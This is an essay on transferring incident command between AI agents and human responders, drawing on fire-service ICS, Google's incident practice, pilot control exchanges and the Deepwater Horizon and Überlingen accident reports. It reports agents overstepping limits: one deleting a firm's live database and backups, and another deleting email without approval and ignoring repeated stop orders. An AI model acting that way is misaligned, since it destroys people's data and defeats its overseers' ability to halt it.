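# Handing Over Authority Between AI Agents and Human Responders in a Crisis

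## Crises, command and the agents that now respond first

When an emergency outlasts one shift, or becomes too large for the person who found it to manage, somebody else has to take charge while the work continues. A handoff is the transfer of authority and knowledge from one party to another. Hospitals and industrial plants often call it a handover. Fire services, hospitals and airlines have practised handoffs between people for decades. In a newer kind of handoff, one party is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in the world or in software rather than only giving advice. The other is usually a responder, a person who acts to contain or repair the crisis, such as a firefighter, a nurse, a plant operator or a software engineer. The outgoing party is the one that gives up command, and the incoming party is the one that takes it.

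### A database move at 02:10

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the database behind a company's payments is failing at 02:10, and an agent starts moving it to a backup site. The agent has to stop the old site from accepting payments, let the copy at the backup site catch up with the last transactions, make that copy the live database, and then point the company's other software at it. The agent pages the engineer on duty at 02:19, and she opens her laptop at 02:24. Some of the software already uses the backup site and some does not. She cannot tell which steps have finished, or whether the agent is waiting for her decision or will carry on without it.

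She has the passwords to restart the old site at once. If she does that while the agent is bringing the copy live, both sites may take payments, leaving the company with two ledgers that disagree. If she and the agent both wait, nobody repairs anything. In *From Assistance to Agency*, a paper on agents in the pipelines that build and release software, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) warn that unclear authority between an agent and an engineer can delay the repair or produce conflicting actions. They raise this as a research problem and do not measure how often it happens.

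The engineer lacks authority, situational context, and clarity about who is responsible for the work already under way. A handoff can provide any one of these without the others.

Authority is the recognised right to decide and act. It is separate from the technical ability to act, which the engineer and the agent both have here. That difference led to a 30-hour outage in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent sent the cloud provider a single command, which required only working access and deleted the firm's live database and its backups.

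Situational context is what the incoming party must know to act safely: the current state, what the outgoing party has done, what is still under way, and what is forbidden. Prohibitions are easy to leave out because dashboards don't show them. Suppose the finance team has ruled out a return to the old site until it has reconciled the night's transactions. This is a binding constraint, a condition that forbids an action until someone meets it. An engineer who doesn't know about it can violate it with a restart that seems sensible.

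The copying of the last transactions, still running at 02:24, is an in-flight action, meaning one that somebody has started or ordered but that has not yet finished or been confirmed. Somebody must see it through or stop it. Even after a full briefing and a clear "you have command", it can be left without an owner if the agent treats the copying as the engineer's job and she assumes the agent is still monitoring it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, classes deleting a database as irreversible and drafting an email as reversible, and calls for stricter controls on irreversible actions. A database move goes from reversible to irreversible as it proceeds. At 02:12 the engineer could probably have called it off. Once the new site has taken an hour of payments,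 going back means losing or re-entering them.

### The Incident Command System

Fire services had to settle who decides in a crisis long before software companies did. Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 structures. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) reports that the fire services cooperated well but had no central source of current facts, so they struggled to set priorities for scarce crews. Heavy radio traffic spread over many frequencies made it hard for units to reach each other, and each service had its own vocabulary, organisation and procedures. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* adds that lines of authority were unclear and too many people reported to one supervisor.

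Congress funded research on the problem in 1971, and the next year the Forest Service and six Californian agencies began a joint programme, FIRESCOPE. Its main product was the Incident Command System (ICS), which agencies adopted slowly. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies agreed common terms and procedures in 1976 and used parts of the system on wildfires in 1978. By 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California used it widely, and increasingly for emergencies other than fires. Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* reports that FIRESCOPE later became the model for the National Incident Management System. ICS is now the American standard for emergencies of every kind.

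On most incidents, a single incident commander is responsible for the whole response at any one time. The commander sets the objectives and priorities and approves the plan. Responders may set up sections under the commander for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration, but only as the incident grows. A commander may also have a deputy, who must hold the same qualifications and be ready to take over at any time.

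The underlying rule is unity of command, under which each responder reports to exactly one supervisor. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, teaches in its training course *Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response* that the rule is meant to prevent confusion from conflicting directives. It warns trainees not to confuse this with unified command, in which several commanders jointly manage an incident that no single agency has the authority or the resources to run alone. The commanders make decisions together from one command post, but each firefighter still has one boss. Leaders can therefore share decisions as long as the people doing the work receive one set of orders. In the payments case, the agent needs one supervisor, and the engineer has to know whether she is that supervisor.

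### Software teams borrow the system

Google based its incident procedure on ICS. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, keeps the commander and adds leads for operations, communications and planning. The commander holds every role they have not delegated, and only the operations team may change the system during an incident.

The chapter illustrates that last rule with a fictional outage. Mary, the engineer on duty, is trying to restore a failing service. She calls in a colleague, who phones a third engineer, Malcolm. Malcolm is sure he knows the fix and installs it without telling Mary. The remaining servers restart with his change and crash. Google calls this freelancing. An agent that starts a repair because an alarm fired, with nobody in the response directing it, is in much the same position as Malcolm, however good its diagnosis.

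PagerDuty, a company whose product alerts engineers to faults, runs its incidents on similar lines, and Google's *Incident Response* describes the two systems together. (That chapter dates ICS to 1968, two years before the fires that prompted it.)

Most of these incidents begin with an engineer who is on call, meaning available day or night to work on live systems within minutes of an alert. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users touch directly and thirty for less urgent ones. Many teams also name a secondary engineer, who may catch alerts that the primary misses. The response times follow from the service's availability target. A service that promises to be up 99.99 per cent of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. If payments failed at 02:10 and stayed down until the engineer logged in at 02:24, the company had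 already used up its quarterly allowance, even though she answered her page in five minutes. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to let an agent start before the engineer logs in.

After a significant incident, the team writes a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions taken, the root causes and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Published postmortems are some of the best evidence on how software handoffs go wrong.

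### Agents that arrive first

Agents already respond first in software operations and on the road. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu describes an alarm that fired at 02:33 one Sunday at Amazon's coding service, Kiro. An agent had a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. Other agents also make repairs. The AI company Cognition says in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that its agent takes most engineering alerts first at one customer and often fixes medium-severity faults before paging anyone. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a NeuBird product that makes an agent the incident commander; some of NeuBird's customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day. When a blackout darkened San Francisco's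 traffic signals in December 2025, driverless taxis were at the junctions before any human helper had looked at them.

The Kiro handoff was easy mainly because the team gives its unattended agents read-only access by default, so the engineer inherited a document and no half-finished repair. Some practitioners want agents to stay read-only during incidents. Beth Adele Long, a software incident specialist interviewed by Salter (2026) in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, argues that any access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that models are superb at reading logs but still confuse correlation with cause. Commercial products are nevertheless moving towards agents that can make changes, which makes handoffs harder.

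### Directions of transfer

An agent may pass command to a person, usually through an escalation, a request that the person decide or take over. The software developer Boris Tane wants agents to do all the first response and page a human only for something "genuinely novel". Hochstein (2026) reports this argument warily in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, noting that on-call agents are control automation built from extremely complex software. Under Tane's design, the people paged would also handle only the strangest faults, with no routine ones to keep them in practice.

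A person can also give command to an agent, either before the crisis or during it. This is usually called delegation, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines as the transfer of authority to execute a task, so that a system can perform it on a user's behalf. Someone who delegates normally stays within reach, but an engineer who repairs the worst of the damage by hand, gives the rest back to the agent at 04:00 and goes to bed has done something closer to a shift change. She should brief the agent, because it may still be working from the state of the system at 02:24, before she changed anything. Barnes and colleagues include limits and recourse in their definition of authority transfer, and in a crisis recourse means that she can take command back.

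Command may also pass from one person to another while agents keep running. People commonly hand over command mid-incident. During a Google cloud outage that lasted six hours and forty minutes, the first commander, in London, passed command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle before the scheduled shift change. In 2017, PagerDuty changed commanders every four hours during a ten-hour incident. If agents had been involved in either case, the outgoing commander might have told one to divert traffic and approved in advance a restart by another if error rates rose. Those orders would remain in effect after the handover. ICS already requires a briefing for the new commander and an announcement to all personnel, according to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, but an announcement by radio or chat has no effect on an agent that does not take orders through that channel.

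Tomašev and colleagues add delegation from one agent to another, for instance from a coordinating agent to its sub-agents. A person who takes over from the coordinator also takes over its sub-agents, and may not know they exist.

### How an agent differs from a colleague going off shift

A nurse who has handed over her patients goes home, which does much to enforce the transfer, but an agent keeps running until something stops it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an agent to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval, and it began deleting. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she asks at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then orders it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it continues to issue commands. She had to shut it down at the computer that hosted it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).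 This is one user's report about one inbox. But nobody disputed that Yue was in charge, and her orders had no effect on what the agent did during those minutes.

Speed makes this worse. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, less time than a person needs to read an alert. In Salter's interview, Long objects to write access because responders would have to "unwind a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed". Briefings also go out of date faster. A human colleague's account of the system is usually still true when she finishes giving it, but an agent that keeps working can make its summary false before the engineer finishes reading it.

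A responder may also find several agents where she expects one. The Kiro team planned for ten agents investigating the same incident in parallel, and built a shared record so that they would file one request for help instead of ten. If an order to stop reaches only one of those agents, the other nine keep working. FEMA suggests about five subordinates per supervisor for people, but nobody knows whether that number applies to agents.

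The Kiro agent logs every step of an incident, which should help because tired engineers forget things, but a full log is difficult to read. In the Google outage, where people did the work, the chat log ran to 26,000 words, which takes an hour and three-quarters to read at 250 words a minute. Somarouthu's team found that its early agents' step-by-step posts were accurate but too noisy, so its agents now put one short message in the thread and the rest in a work log. The engineer who joins at 02:24 will read the short message, so what she knows about the payments database depends on what the agent included in it.

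## How command passes from one person to another

Wildfire agencies treat a change of commander as a hazard in itself. *Fireline Handbook*, a field manual for American wildfire crews, calls it historically one of the most dangerous phases of an incident. NWCG's *Transfer of Command*, a safety note from the group that sets standards for wildfire staff, warns that the change raises the risk to crews on fires of any size. The causes it lists include poor briefings, overloaded radio channels, crews the commander doesn't know about, and crews who don't know who the commander is. Neither document gives accident figures, so the warning rests on firefighters' experience. The ICS course handout *Transfer of Command* sets out a five-step procedure for the change.

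### The five steps

The incoming commander first looks over the incident with the current one, in person if possible, to avoid inheriting a mistake. A captain who has fought a fire from the front of a building for twenty minutes may describe what he has seen accurately but know nothing about the back, and someone who has only heard the description can't tell what is missing.

The current commander then briefs the incoming one, following a set list of topics and usually using a written form (ICS 201). The current commander must give the briefing personally, because a second-hand account would lose whatever only that person knows, and should give it face to face. Hesselmeyer argues in *Transfer of Command*, an article for fire officers, that meeting in person reduces misunderstandings and gives the newcomer a general feel for the incident.

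A well-briefed commander may still lack permission to act, so *ICS 300*, a more detailed course, adds a sixth step here, the delegation of authority. The head of the responsible agency sets out the new commander's legal and financial powers and their limits, in writing where the agency requires it. Under Phoenix Fire Department's *Command Procedures* (2018), command of a very large incident cannot pass to a specialist management team until both the team and the local authority have signed a written delegation.

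The incoming commander then chooses when to take over, so that a tired predecessor doesn't hand command to someone who isn't ready, or hand it over halfway through a dangerous manoeuvre. *Fireline Handbook* calls for the two commanders to agree on an exact time, preferably at the start of a new operational period (the period covered by one action plan). Members of the new team can move into their posts earlier, but they don't take control until the agreed time.

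At that time, the agency's headquarters, the section heads and everyone working on the incident must hear about the change. A crew that misses the news may keep taking orders from someone who no longer knows the full situation. Since the news won't reach everybody at once, NWCG advises crews to stay in contact with their old supervisor while they establish contact with the new one.

Finally, the new commander may give the previous one another job. According to the handout, this keeps someone with first-hand knowledge on the incident and lets the previous commander gain experience by watching how it develops. A definite job probably also discourages the previous commander from giving orders out of habit. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's manual page *Incident Commander* allows a new commander to keep all the previous ones as staff.

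At a house fire, the whole procedure can take a few minutes. In Hesselmeyer's hypothetical example, a battalion chief radios that he has arrived and finds the officer of the first engine, who briefs him on the fire and the crews. The chief then announces that he has been briefed and is taking command, and that the engine officer will now run operations. Hesselmeyer prefers this to a chief radioing "on scene, assuming command" on arrival, and so taking charge without a proper briefing. He accepts that many emergencies leave no time for every step.

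### Who is in command at each moment

In Phoenix, when an incident needs several crews, the first fire department member to arrive automatically takes command, whatever their rank, and announces it in the first radio report. For wildfires, the National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Management and Response* (2023) assigns command to the first person on the scene who is qualified as a commander at any level. If the fire exceeds that qualification, the commander must keep managing it within their own capability until a replacement takes over.

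A better-qualified officer who arrives later does not automatically become the commander. FEMA's *Transfer of Command* gives that officer three options: take command under the agency's rules, leave the present commander in place and monitor the work, or ask for someone more qualified. Under Phoenix's procedures, the incident commander "outranks everybody", and a chief who wants to change how someone is running an incident must come to the scene and go through the transfer. This is sensible because a chief who has just arrived may know less about the fire than anyone else there. If rank alone decided command, crews would also have to work out whose orders counted each time a senior officer arrived.

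Immediate danger is an exception. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Command Responsibility* tells superiors not to hesitate to take control if they think it necessary. Phoenix lets anyone start corrective action in an extreme safety situation, provided they notify the commander. The Phoenix rule has the advantage of separating emergency intervention from transfer of command, so a firefighter who orders a crew out of a collapsing building does not take over the rest of the incident.

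FEMA also wants everyone to know what time a transfer takes effect. If crews hear that the chief takes command from the captain at 18:00, they know to follow the captain's orders until then. Without the time, they would have to guess which of the two is in command.

Command must never be vacant. According to FEMA's *Incident Commander*, it is the only ICS position that is always filled. The outgoing commander stays in charge until the transfer is complete, even if the replacement is late or the briefing is slow. Phoenix forbids officers to pass command to anyone who has not yet reached the scene, because this creates a "gap" in which an officer who can see the fire has given up command to someone who cannot. Under Phoenix's rules, if a commander fails to answer several radio calls, an officer who arrives later takes command, announces it, and starts checking that the missing crew is safe.

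### Unified command

Several agencies are sometimes responsible for the same incident. After a chemical spill, the fire department has to contain the material and rescue people, the police have to evacuate the area, and the public works department has to clean up. *ICS 300* explains that the designers of ICS saw early that such incidents posed a problem, because putting one agency's commander in charge of everybody would sometimes have been illegal or politically unwise. They considered dividing these incidents by area or function, with each agency running its own part. That was the simplest solution politically, but they rejected it as costly and ineffective and created unified command instead.

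Before the first planning meeting, the agencies' commanders meet privately. Each explains what their agency is unable or not allowed to do. They agree on objectives and priorities and choose one operations chief, who directs the crews of every agency. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, each partner keeps authority over its own personnel and equipment, but all work from a single action plan.

Unified command needs one set of objectives because the designers also held that every incident needs one person with the authority to direct the work on the ground. If the police want a road closed for an evacuation and public works wants it open for its tankers, the crew at the junction cannot obey both. Unified command requires the commanders to settle the disagreement among themselves before any order reaches that crew.

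People join unified command because they are responsible for the incident, and being useful is not enough. According to Fire Engineering's *Unified Command at Wildfires*, a neighbouring fire chief who comes to help is at most a deputy or a representative of another agency.

### Spoken exchanges of control

Pilots use a much shorter procedure. *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), published by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, attributes many accidents to pilots who misunderstood which of them was flying, particularly instructors and their students. It recommends a three-step spoken exchange in which the instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student replies "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first phrase. It also recommends a visual check that the other pilot has the controls. When a student gives control back, the student keeps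 flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls", so that someone is always flying the aircraft.

In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls and calmly announces it. The student must then let go, because a frightened student can be strong enough to fight the instructor for the aircraft. Students sometimes hold on in calmer conditions too. *You have the flight controls*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes a candidate in a practical exam whose hands and feet crept back to the controls until the other pilot could feel him steering. It advises making sure both pilots know who is not supposed to be in control.

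Google hands over incident command through a spoken exchange. The outgoing commander brings the successor up to date, by phone or video if they are in different places, and then says "You're now the incident commander, okay?" The outgoing commander stays on the call until the successor firmly accepts, and the rest of the team is then told who is in charge. In Google's fictional example of a well-run outage, the commander starts looking for replacements at 5 pm, everyone joins a short call at 5:45, and the handoff happens at 6. Under a similar rule at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, the outgoing commander finishes the briefing, asks "Are you now assuming control?" and waits for a yes.

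The pilots' phrases establish only who is flying. That is enough when both people have been watching the same instruments, but an engineer who has just woken up needs Google's longer version, which starts with a briefing.

### Applying the steps to an agent

These procedures were written for human commanders, and nobody has tested the five steps on handoffs with agents. How well the steps would work for those handoffs is therefore a matter of argument, and the payments case is a convenient example to argue from.

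The rules about who holds command apply almost directly here. When the agent pages the engineer at 02:19, she is like an officer still on the way to the fire. If the agent's responsibility ends when it sends the page, nobody is in command for at least five minutes, so the agent should stay in charge until she accepts. The wildfire rule for a commander whose fire has outgrown them is a good guide until then. The agent can continue the work it is authorised and able to do, such as copying the last transactions, and leave any decision beyond its authority to her.

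Logging in should not give her command either, since at 02:24 she knows less about the move than the agent has recorded. A company that wants a human to be accountable might still give a person command at login, but she would then be in command before she understood the incident. As a compromise, Phoenix's emergency rule lets her order the agent to stop at any time without taking over the whole incident. But stopping may leave the database half moved, and someone still has to be responsible for it.

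A database has no physical scene for an engineer and an agent to walk round together, so the joint assessment needs a substitute. The engineer needs to check for herself, for instance by querying both databases to see which is accepting payments and comparing the results with the agent's summary. Reading the summary isn't enough, because that is already the briefing. If the results and the summary differ, either the agent made a mistake or the situation has changed since it wrote the summary, and she should find out which before she accepts command.

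A face-to-face briefing also lets the outgoing commander see whether the newcomer understands. An agent that posts a message in a chat channel can't see this, and an engineer who presses "acknowledge" on her pager may only be silencing the alert. Google's rule suggests that the two parties don't need to be in the same room if they can talk live and end with a clear acceptance. When taking over from an agent, the engineer could state in her own words what is still running and what is forbidden, and the agent could check her account against its records and point out anything she missed.

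When a human hands command to an agent, the agent's acceptance is weak evidence that it has taken over. A language model can produce the sentence "I have command" whether or not anything else in the software has changed. The pilots' visual check is more useful. If the engineer hands the repair back at 04:00, she should confirm that the agent is working on it from the current state of the system. If she is taking command, she should check that the agent has stopped issuing orders of its own. Summer Yue's repeated orders to her email agent show why a spoken or typed instruction may not be enough. Technical controls can enforce the change more reliably than a statement from either party.

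Choosing the moment is easier in one respect, because an agent doesn't get tired and need relief as a fire captain does at the end of a long shift. The engineer can therefore take as long over the briefing as the outage allows. The natural time for the transfer is between two stages of the move, for example after the copying has finished and before the backup becomes the live database. Software can also record the effective time to the second. Notice of the transfer is still required, but it must also go to any other agents at work and any automated tools still carrying out earlier orders.

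Delegation of authority carries over too, but an agent handing over command can't give the engineer powers it never had. If the finance team has forbidden a return to the old site, accepting command from the agent doesn't entitle her to overrule finance. Her authority has to come from the company, preferably through a rule written before the outage.

Unified command is a poor model for a person and an agent working together. Its members represent organisations that have their own responsibility for the incident. An agent has no such responsibility, so its role is closer to that of a neighbouring chief who comes to help. The model fits better when an outage affects two companies, such as a payments firm and its cloud provider, and both have agents working on it. The two human commanders could agree on objectives and appoint one operations lead to direct both companies' agents.

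Reassigning the outgoing commander is the step that gains most when that commander is an agent. At 05:00 the agent can still answer questions about what it did at 02:12, with its log available, when a human predecessor might be asleep. An agent that handed over because the problem was beyond it should become an assistant rather than a deputy. A deputy has to be fit to take over, but FEMA's *Functional Areas and Positions* also describes assistants, who have a lower level of qualification and responsibility. The agent can answer questions, watch the system and carry out specific orders. If the engineer goes quiet, it should page another person rather than take command back on its own initiative.

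The handout's other advantage, that the previous commander learns by watching, doesn't automatically apply to an agent. Unless somebody saves the lessons or uses them in training, the agent may start the next outage without them. An agent that stays on may also keep the access it used in command, so it could still make changes after handing over. The engineer can let it keep reading the logs but withdraw its permission to change anything without her order.

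## How unclear command duplicates, drops and contradicts actions

When command is unclear, two parties may both do a task because each thinks it is theirs, or neither may do it because each thinks it belongs to the other. They may also undo each other's work because they are acting on different ideas of what is happening.

All three could happen in the payments outage. Suppose the move to the backup site loses forty payments that somebody has to re-enter. If the engineer and the agent both re-enter them, forty customers pay twice. If each leaves the job to the other, the payments stay missing. If the engineer restarts the old site while the agent is still finishing the move, they are working against each other.

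### Who thinks the task is theirs

The outcome depends on what each party takes to be its job. An agent may not have beliefs as a person does, but its instructions and records lead it to treat a task as its own or someone else's.

| The engineer thinks the task belongs to | The agent acts as if the task belongs to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| herself | the engineer | She does it |
| the agent | itself | The agent does it |
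| herself | itself | Both do it, or they undo each other's work |
| the agent | the engineer | Nobody does it |

When both parties claim a task, they repeat each other's work if they agree about the situation and may undo it if they don't. They can also undo each other's work when they agree about who owns each task, because separate tasks can affect the same equipment. For example, the engineer may be responsible for stopping customers' errors and the agent for moving the database, but her restart still interferes with the agent's move.

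Giving each task to one named party prevents duplicated and dropped work. To prevent contradictory actions, the parties also need the same understanding of the situation and a rule for whose order applies when they disagree.

Dropped tasks are probably the hardest to notice. A duplicated payment appears twice in the ledger, and a setting that two parties keep changing back and forth shows up in the logs. A task that nobody did leaves no entry, so people find out about it from the consequences.

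Google's story of Mary and Malcolm illustrates a contradiction, but it is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often contradictions happen. Official accident investigations are better evidence because investigators can reconstruct who ordered what and when, sometimes to the second.

### Permission for something already tried

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst up from a well beneath Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig about 40 miles off Louisiana, and exploded. Eleven people died, and the rig sank two days later. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a command split between two people. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The master, or ship's captain, was in charge while it travelled between wells and in any emergency. The rig's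 operator, Transocean, could split command this way because the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had made a clerical error and listed it in the wrong category.

The operations manual allowed only one person to be in charge at any moment. In an emergency, the manager had to pass command to the master. They could do this verbally if they noted the time, and they had to announce it over the loudspeakers whenever possible. These steps resemble those of the Incident Command System. Nobody carried them out that night. The manager was in his cabin, and the master was on the bridge showing visiting executives around.

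The rig's emergency disconnect system was designed to seal the well and detach the rig from it, which would have cut off the fire's fuel. Soon after the explosions, the subsea supervisor came to the bridge and told the master he was activating it. The master replied, "No, calm down," and told him they were not disconnecting. The supervisor went to the control panel anyway. A BP manager standing beside it first told him the crew had shut the well, then agreed that he should press the button. He pressed it, and the panel appeared to show a normal sequence, but the rig had no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel.

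About five minutes later, the installation manager reached the bridge. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it, and gave the order. The supervisor answered that he had already pressed the disconnect button.

The manual already gave the master the authority he asked for, but the Coast Guard's investigators found that he didn't know he was allowed to activate the system. He treated the decision as the manager's, and the manager wasn't there, so for those five minutes nobody on the bridge took responsibility for it. The decision was made only because a subordinate ignored an order. The master's later order duplicated the supervisor's action, but this did no harm because the button didn't work.

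The two official investigations disagree about how much the confusion mattered. The US Coast Guard concluded that the confusion "may have" affected the decision to disconnect, but could not determine whether the master reacted as he did because he was indecisive, lacked training, or had not been properly handed command. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) accepts that people were confused about who could decide, but finds no indication that this helped cause the disaster.

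The Marshall Islands had a reason to play down the confusion, since its own error had allowed the divided command and the Coast Guard had criticised its oversight of the rig. But the timeline supports its conclusion on one point. The disconnect had already failed by the time the master asked for permission, so asking did no harm. The case shows that divided command can produce hesitation and repeated orders even when a manual assigns authority clearly, but not that anyone died as a result. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator still recommended that operators explain to everyone who joins a rig how the two leaders' roles change in an emergency.

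### Alarms and fire hoses without an owner

The more serious command failures on Deepwater Horizon may have been tasks that nobody took on. When gas reached the rig, alarms went off on the bridge. The officer on watch had access to controls that could shut down the engines, which might otherwise ignite the gas. When the engine control room phoned her to ask what was going on, she didn't mention the gas alarms or tell the engineers to shut the engines down, and nobody else did either.

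This was more a gap in the rig's procedures than a personal lapse. The detection system raised an alarm, but the crew had to order the shutdown, and neither their procedures nor their training covered when to order it. The US Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. It also recognised that the decision was difficult, because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig in place, and drifting could have damaged the connection to the well.

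A software team can create the same gap with an agent that diagnoses faults but doesn't repair them. The agent posts an accurate warning in a channel that twelve engineers read, and each assumes another will deal with it. The warning needs to go to a named person who knows what they are allowed to do about it, and a better diagnosis wouldn't remove that need.

Nobody commanded the firefighting for more than a day. Eleven vessels came to spray water on the burning rig. The Coast Guard concentrated on searching for the missing workers, as its policy required, and did not take charge of the firefighting. Transocean never wrote a salvage plan, and the one guidance document it produced didn't name anyone at the scene to direct the vessels. A salvage contractor began to take charge late on 21 April.

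Until then, the vessels directed massive quantities of water at the rig without much thought for what would happen if it got into the hull. Each crew was sensibly putting water on a fire, but nobody was responsible for the combined effect. The investigators couldn't establish whether the water made the rig sink sooner, because it also cooled a structure that might otherwise have collapsed in the heat. The same problem could arise if several agents each responded to a slow database by restarting one of the servers that depend on it. One restart might be reasonable, but ten at once could take the whole service down.

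### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow towards Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The planes were at the same height over southern Germany, and their paths crossed near Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects other aircraft without help from the ground. It first alerts the pilots to nearby traffic, then, if a collision becomes likely, orders one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

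| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew start to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
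| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their descent to Zurich, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the captain replied, meaning the controller. The copilot objected again eight seconds before the collision, but none of the others pursued the objection. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

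Either order would probably have worked without the other. According to the BFU, the controller gave his instruction too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The investigators also assume that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. In that case, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. A second layer of protection normally helps, but these two cancelled each other out because nothing coordinated them. A company that adds a repair agent to a system that engineers already watch faces a similar risk.

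The people involved understood the situation differently. The controller could see both aircraft on radar, but he didn't know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend, because TCAS did not send its orders to the ground. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned to a delayed Airbus whose crew had already called him twice on another frequency.

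The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the copilot had just returned from the lavatory and the frequency was busy. When the report came, it overlapped with a call from the Airbus. The Tupolev's crew knew about both orders, but they made their decision without taking into account that TCAS was very likely telling the other aircraft to descend.

The rules made this worse because they didn't make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. TCAS was designed as a last resort that took priority over the controller. But its manufacturer's guide for pilots described it as a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The Boeing's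 operator had based its training on a clearer American document. Each crew could therefore believe it was following the rules while descending towards the other. The BFU listed the contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident, and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS order among the immediate causes.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS whatever the controller tells them, unless doing so is too dangerous. This would settle which order takes priority when the two conflict. In 2004 it also recommended developing a link that would show controllers the orders TCAS gives, so that they would have the same information as the pilots.

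The lesson is that somebody should decide in advance whether the person or the automation has priority, and everyone should learn the same rule. An engineer shouldn't have to work out at 02:24 whether her order to stop overrides the agent's plan. The TCAS example doesn't mean that automation should generally outrank people, because TCAS performs one narrow manoeuvre, coordinates it with the other aircraft, and works within seconds. An agent moving a payments database has a much broader task, and the engineer may know of a prohibition that the agent doesn't.

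### Dropped tasks in the Zurich control room

The controller in Zurich was also short of help that night, largely because nobody was clearly responsible for certain tasks or for passing on certain information. Technicians working on the centre's equipment had switched off its main telephone system at 21:23. The centre's manual required somebody to tell the neighbouring control centres but didn't say who, and nobody told them.

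At 21:33:24, just over two minutes before the collision, an alarm alerted a controller in Karlsruhe to the two aircraft. He tried to phone Zurich but couldn't get through. Zurich had until 21:33:49 to order a normal descent that would have kept the aircraft properly separated, so a working line would have given the two controllers 25 seconds to achieve that, and longer to prevent the collision itself. If Karlsruhe had known in advance that the phones were off, it would have had a reason to arrange another way to reach Zurich, though the warning still might not have got through.

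The main telephone system came back at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller. Three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen airport came in before the collision, and he answered none of them. The BFU thinks he very probably ignored the ringing because he hadn't been told the phones were working again. This task is easy to drop because people often remember to warn others that a system is going down but forget to tell them when it is back.

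The maintenance had also disabled a visual alarm on the controller's radar screen that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know it was off. The written instructions for the work didn't explain how it would affect his equipment, and neither he nor his colleague had read them.

He could have asked others for help. A second controller was resting, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. A manager was in the control room to support him, and two other colleagues were there to help with the technical work, but he didn't know why any of the three were there. An engineer who takes over an outage likewise needs to know which agents and colleagues are available and what each of them can do, as well as what is broken.

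The telephone notice is the clearest example for anyone who writes procedures. The instruction "The neighbouring centres should be informed" assigns the job to nobody. A company's plan for moving its database might contain a similar line about informing the finance team. If the plan doesn't specify whether the agent or the engineer sends the message, the agent may leave it to the engineer while she assumes it went out automatically.

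### Automation that counteracts its crew

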